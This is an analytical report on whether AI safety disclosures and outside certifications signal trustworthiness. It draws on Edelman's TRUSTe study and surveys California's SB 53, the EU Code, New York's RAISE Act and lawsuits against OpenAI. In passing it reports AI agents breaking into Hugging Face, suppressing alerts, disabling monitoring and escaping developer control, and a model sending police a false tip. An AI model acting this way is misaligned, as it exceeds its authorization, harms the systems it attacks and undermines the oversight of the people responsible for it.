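*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that products with outside approval are not always better than those without it. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most popular sites. He judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up for emails, installed downloads, and recorded any spam or spyware that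 followed.

| Sites | Total | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

The percentages follow from the counts, and certified sites were about 2.2 times as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman also worked out what a seal must do to be informative. Trustworthy sites have to be more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

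P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In his data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) had the seal, compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38%). Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

The seal didn't have to make any site worse for this to happen. Economists call the explanation adverse selection, and it depends on who applies. An unknown site with something to hide has a lot to gain from looking respectable. Suppose there are 9,750 good sites and 250 bad ones, and that 10% of the good sites and 30% of the bad ones apply. The certifier gets 975 good applicants and 75 bad ones. Suppose it approves all the good ones and catches a third of the bad ones. The share of bad sites among those it certifies is:

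50 ÷ (975 + 50) ≈ 4.9%

That is about twice the 2.5% among all sites, even though the certifier made the pool of applicants better.

TRUSTe wasn't very strict either. It relied heavily on what sites reported about themselves, charged them up to $7,999 a year, and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003, it concluded that none required a site to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes before they were certified. This doesn't refute his findings, because a certifier can turn away 12% of applicants and still approve a worse-than-average group.

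A fairer objection is that the study judged sites on things TRUSTe didn't promise to check. TRUSTe's seal covered privacy, and a site could follow its privacy policy while sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman replies in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that if SiteAdvisor calls a site bad and TRUSTe gives it a seal, most users will side with SiteAdvisor. That is probably true, since few visitors would have known exactly what the seal covered. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

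The gap is also smaller among sites with downloads or sign-up forms. This comparison is fairer because such sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and may also be more likely to seek a seal. Edelman's coefficients imply that about 7% of the popular certified sites in this group were untrustworthy, compared with about 5% of similar sites without the seal. The difference is still statistically significant, but it is smaller than the headline result, in which certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

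Edelman thought that BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy. It examined applicants in more detail, which fits the theory, but an average group of that size would have had only about seven untrustworthy sites, so luck could explain the difference. Among sites with downloads or forms, the published coefficient suggests that BBBOnLine's sites were less trustworthy, though it isn't statistically significant. The evidence in favor of BBBOnLine's seal is much weaker than the evidence that TRUSTe's was a bad sign.

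Unlike TRUSTe, METR doesn't sell a seal, and it publishes its objections along with its agreement. But the selection problem could still arise with AI evaluators. OpenAI's pilot came after its models had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that METR also investigated, so using outside evaluators isn't a sign that a company has had fewer problems. A developer with weak safeguards could also invite a lenient evaluator, keep the scope small, and advertise the result. Readers can therefore conclude little from an outside body's name on a system card unless they know what the body could see and whether it has ever published anything the developer didn't like.

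## Laws that require published safety reports

The adverse selection that Edelman found depended on websites choosing whether to apply for a seal. AI developers used to have a similar choice about safety reports, and in 2025 three released models without safety reports. Since January 1, 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The European Union has related rules, and New York's take effect in 2027.

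### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is based partly on the prediction that disclosure will increase public trust. In the bill's opening findings, the Legislature states that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit" from access to information about frontier models, but the findings cite no study of this effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the governor's office also said in a press release that the law "builds public trust".

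SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report with seven basic facts, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. "Large" developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Their reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can include the report in a system card.

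The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without supervision or escaped control. A report can therefore satisfy the law without including the information most useful to business buyers, such as how often the model makes things up.

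Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover models without a system card, but the public can't read them. Lawmakers took these assessments out of the public requirements late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis. All frontier developers must also file a confidential report of any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

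Developers may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This would probably cover an honest report of a test that missed a danger. The exemption would be harder to claim for a developer that ran a test five times and described only the one run that found no danger. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

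The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, or roughly $1 million every ten minutes. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that published nothing would break the law but not face this fine.

### The first year

The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned. The report called it "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and officials then check that evidence.

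So far, California's SB 53 has relied more on trust than on verification. An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect safety staff who report violations. This may be its best check on a misleading system card, because those staff know which results the company left out.

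The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November review of how to put the law into practice, describes the law's main value as producing evidence for later policy. It recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have worked within the system, including one now at the Office of Emergency Services and another now at Anthropic. Their experience is useful, but it also gives them a stake in the subject.

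The public record from the first year is mostly system cards and frameworks, which the leading developers were already publishing. There is no public count of the private filings. The state's first anonymized summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and it won't cover the internal risk assessments.

The law also didn't cover the year's most famous incident, the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports this gap and notes that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called it a mistake. Most types of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. The remaining type involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

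Even when an incident must be reported, the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers it. Anthropic took more than two months to notice that Claude had sent the police a false tip. A developer that took as long to discover a reportable incident could still meet the deadline.

### Europe and New York

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the compulsory AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to writing a safety framework, assessing each model against it and sending a detailed report to the European Commission's AI Office. They also commit to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, whereas SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which such evaluators were involved.

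OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show its compliance another way. The Commission has been able to fine these developers under the Act since August 2, 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law won't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the law closer to California's, partly by defining large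 developers by revenue, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the core transparency requirements remain largely intact. A new office in the state's financial regulator will write detailed rules.

| | California | EU Code and AI Act | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the public gets | Framework and a report on each model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Similar to California |
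| What officials get | Summaries of risk from internal use | Full framework and model reports | Depends partly on rules to come |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

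For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a European fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But the European system is designed mainly to inform officials, so a customer could learn less from a published European summary than from a developer's voluntary system card.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. A developer that has written one good framework can probably reuse much of it, so each new law should cost less to follow than the last.

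### What disclosure earns from regulators

Publishing a system card has modest legal benefits. In California, a developer can use one as the required report instead of writing a second document. This doesn't exempt the developer from investigation, and the law doesn't reduce penalties for companies that disclose more than they must.

European developers get more. The AI Act lets them rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts formal technical standards. The Act reserves the stronger presumption of compliance for companies that follow those standards. The Commission has also promised signatories a lighter administrative burden, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But developers get these benefits by signing and following the Code, including its private reporting, so publishing a long system card without signing wouldn't be enough.

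Informal goodwill is harder to measure and seems fragile. In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman and by steps OpenAI had taken after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Less than 14 months later, he sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. This shows that an official's good opinion of a developer may not survive a serious incident, but it is weak evidence about safety reports because the earlier goodwill came from conversations and concerned a different problem.

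Public examples of a regulator treating a developer more leniently because of a published evaluation are hard to find. The British AI Security Institute's tests supported OpenAI's rating of Astra, but the institute isn't a regulator, and it ran its own tests instead of relying on OpenAI's.

### Developers accused of breaking their own rules

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so anyone can compare a company's promises with its system cards. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has done this with OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI first disputed a claim that it had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

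A more detailed accusation followed in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI said it would assess every new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories (hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control). The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers.

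OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the new document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. That might be a good answer for hacking, where OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess that risk.

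If the watchdog's account is right, OpenAI either broke its own framework by never assigning the tiers, or assigned them and left required results out of its reports. A court could still find that the Preparedness ratings were close enough to the tiers, but only the attorney general can bring a case. The penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million.

The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that promised only to "consider relevant risks" would be much harder to catch breaking its promise, so the law may encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks.

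### When safety statements become evidence

The lawsuit that California Attorney General Bonta filed against OpenAI on November 16 shows how a company's own safety statements can count against it. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws give Bonta more leverage than SB 53 would. The unfair competition law allows penalties of only up to $2,500 per violation, but one misleading statement can produce many violations. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

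Bonta argues that OpenAI knew the danger and that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable", because the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI had also told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, and Bonta argues that these statements misled customers and the public.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint also cites later admissions by OpenAI. In October, the company disclosed that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and in November its research found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The suit may be the clearest example of a state official relying on a developer's published safety findings, in this case to sue the developer.

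OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been transparent since the break-in. The court hasn't ruled on any of these claims. But a lawyer at another developer could read the complaint and advise their company to publish less.

That advice would be risky, because Bonta also attacks OpenAI for what it didn't disclose. He accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two counts may differ in their definitions and dates, but the gap makes the public disclosures look incomplete.

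Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. A developer can therefore be sued over a danger it described or one it allegedly hid.

A company can't avoid being sued by leaving safety warnings out of its system cards. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about losses too large to insure, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic's candour gave the groups better material, but they also sued SpaceX, whose AI company tied for last place in the transparency index.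 Against SpaceX, the complaint's opening pages quote Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon".

### When everyone has to publish

A mandate makes publication itself much less informative. Suppose half of developers are careful. Without a law, 90% of careful developers publish a safety report and 30% of careless ones do. The chance that a developer with a report is careful is:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

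Once a law makes every developer publish, the share of publishing developers that are careful falls to 50%, the same as among all developers. Buyers also lose a warning sign, because before the law only 12.5% of the developers that published nothing were careful. A developer that still publishes nothing is now breaking the law, though, which is a worse sign than publishing nothing was before.

Readers can still use the contents of a report to tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose an outside evaluator checks every report and confirms 80% of those from careful developers and 20% of those from careless ones. A developer whose report is confirmed then has an 80% chance of being careful, which is higher than when publication was voluntary. Penalties for false statements could have a similar effect if they make lying expensive. California's penalties are too small to deter much lying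 by themselves. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected fine for a false statement is at most $100,000, although lawsuits by misled investors, or by an attorney general under other laws, could cost the company far more.

The best-known evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspection in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. It also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

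The second finding hasn't held up. Using more data, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the grades began. Illness would therefore have fallen anyway, and it fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. It is still plausible that diners responded to the grades, since this criticism concerns illness and not revenue, but it is much less clear that the grades made food safer.

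SB 53 lacks most of the features that made restaurant hygiene grades easy to use. A government inspector decided each grade, every restaurant used the same scale, and customers saw one letter as they walked in. Under SB 53, AI developers write their own reports, choose their own thresholds and publish the results on a website that most customers never visit. Hygiene grades would probably have affected revenue much less if restaurants had written their own long reports and diners had needed to find them.

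Even the simple grades could be distorted. After the cards appeared in Los Angeles, an unusual number of restaurants scored just above 90, the minimum for an A, which suggests that inspectors rounded up borderline cases. AI developers face the same temptation when a result falls near a threshold, and they are grading themselves. An outsider should check borderline judgements such as Anthropic's public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research.

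### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would rely less on developers' own reports. None was law as of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would have to convince an official as well as publish their reasons.

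The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They wouldn't need the companies' permission, unlike the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI already host. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to publish the reports that California requires.
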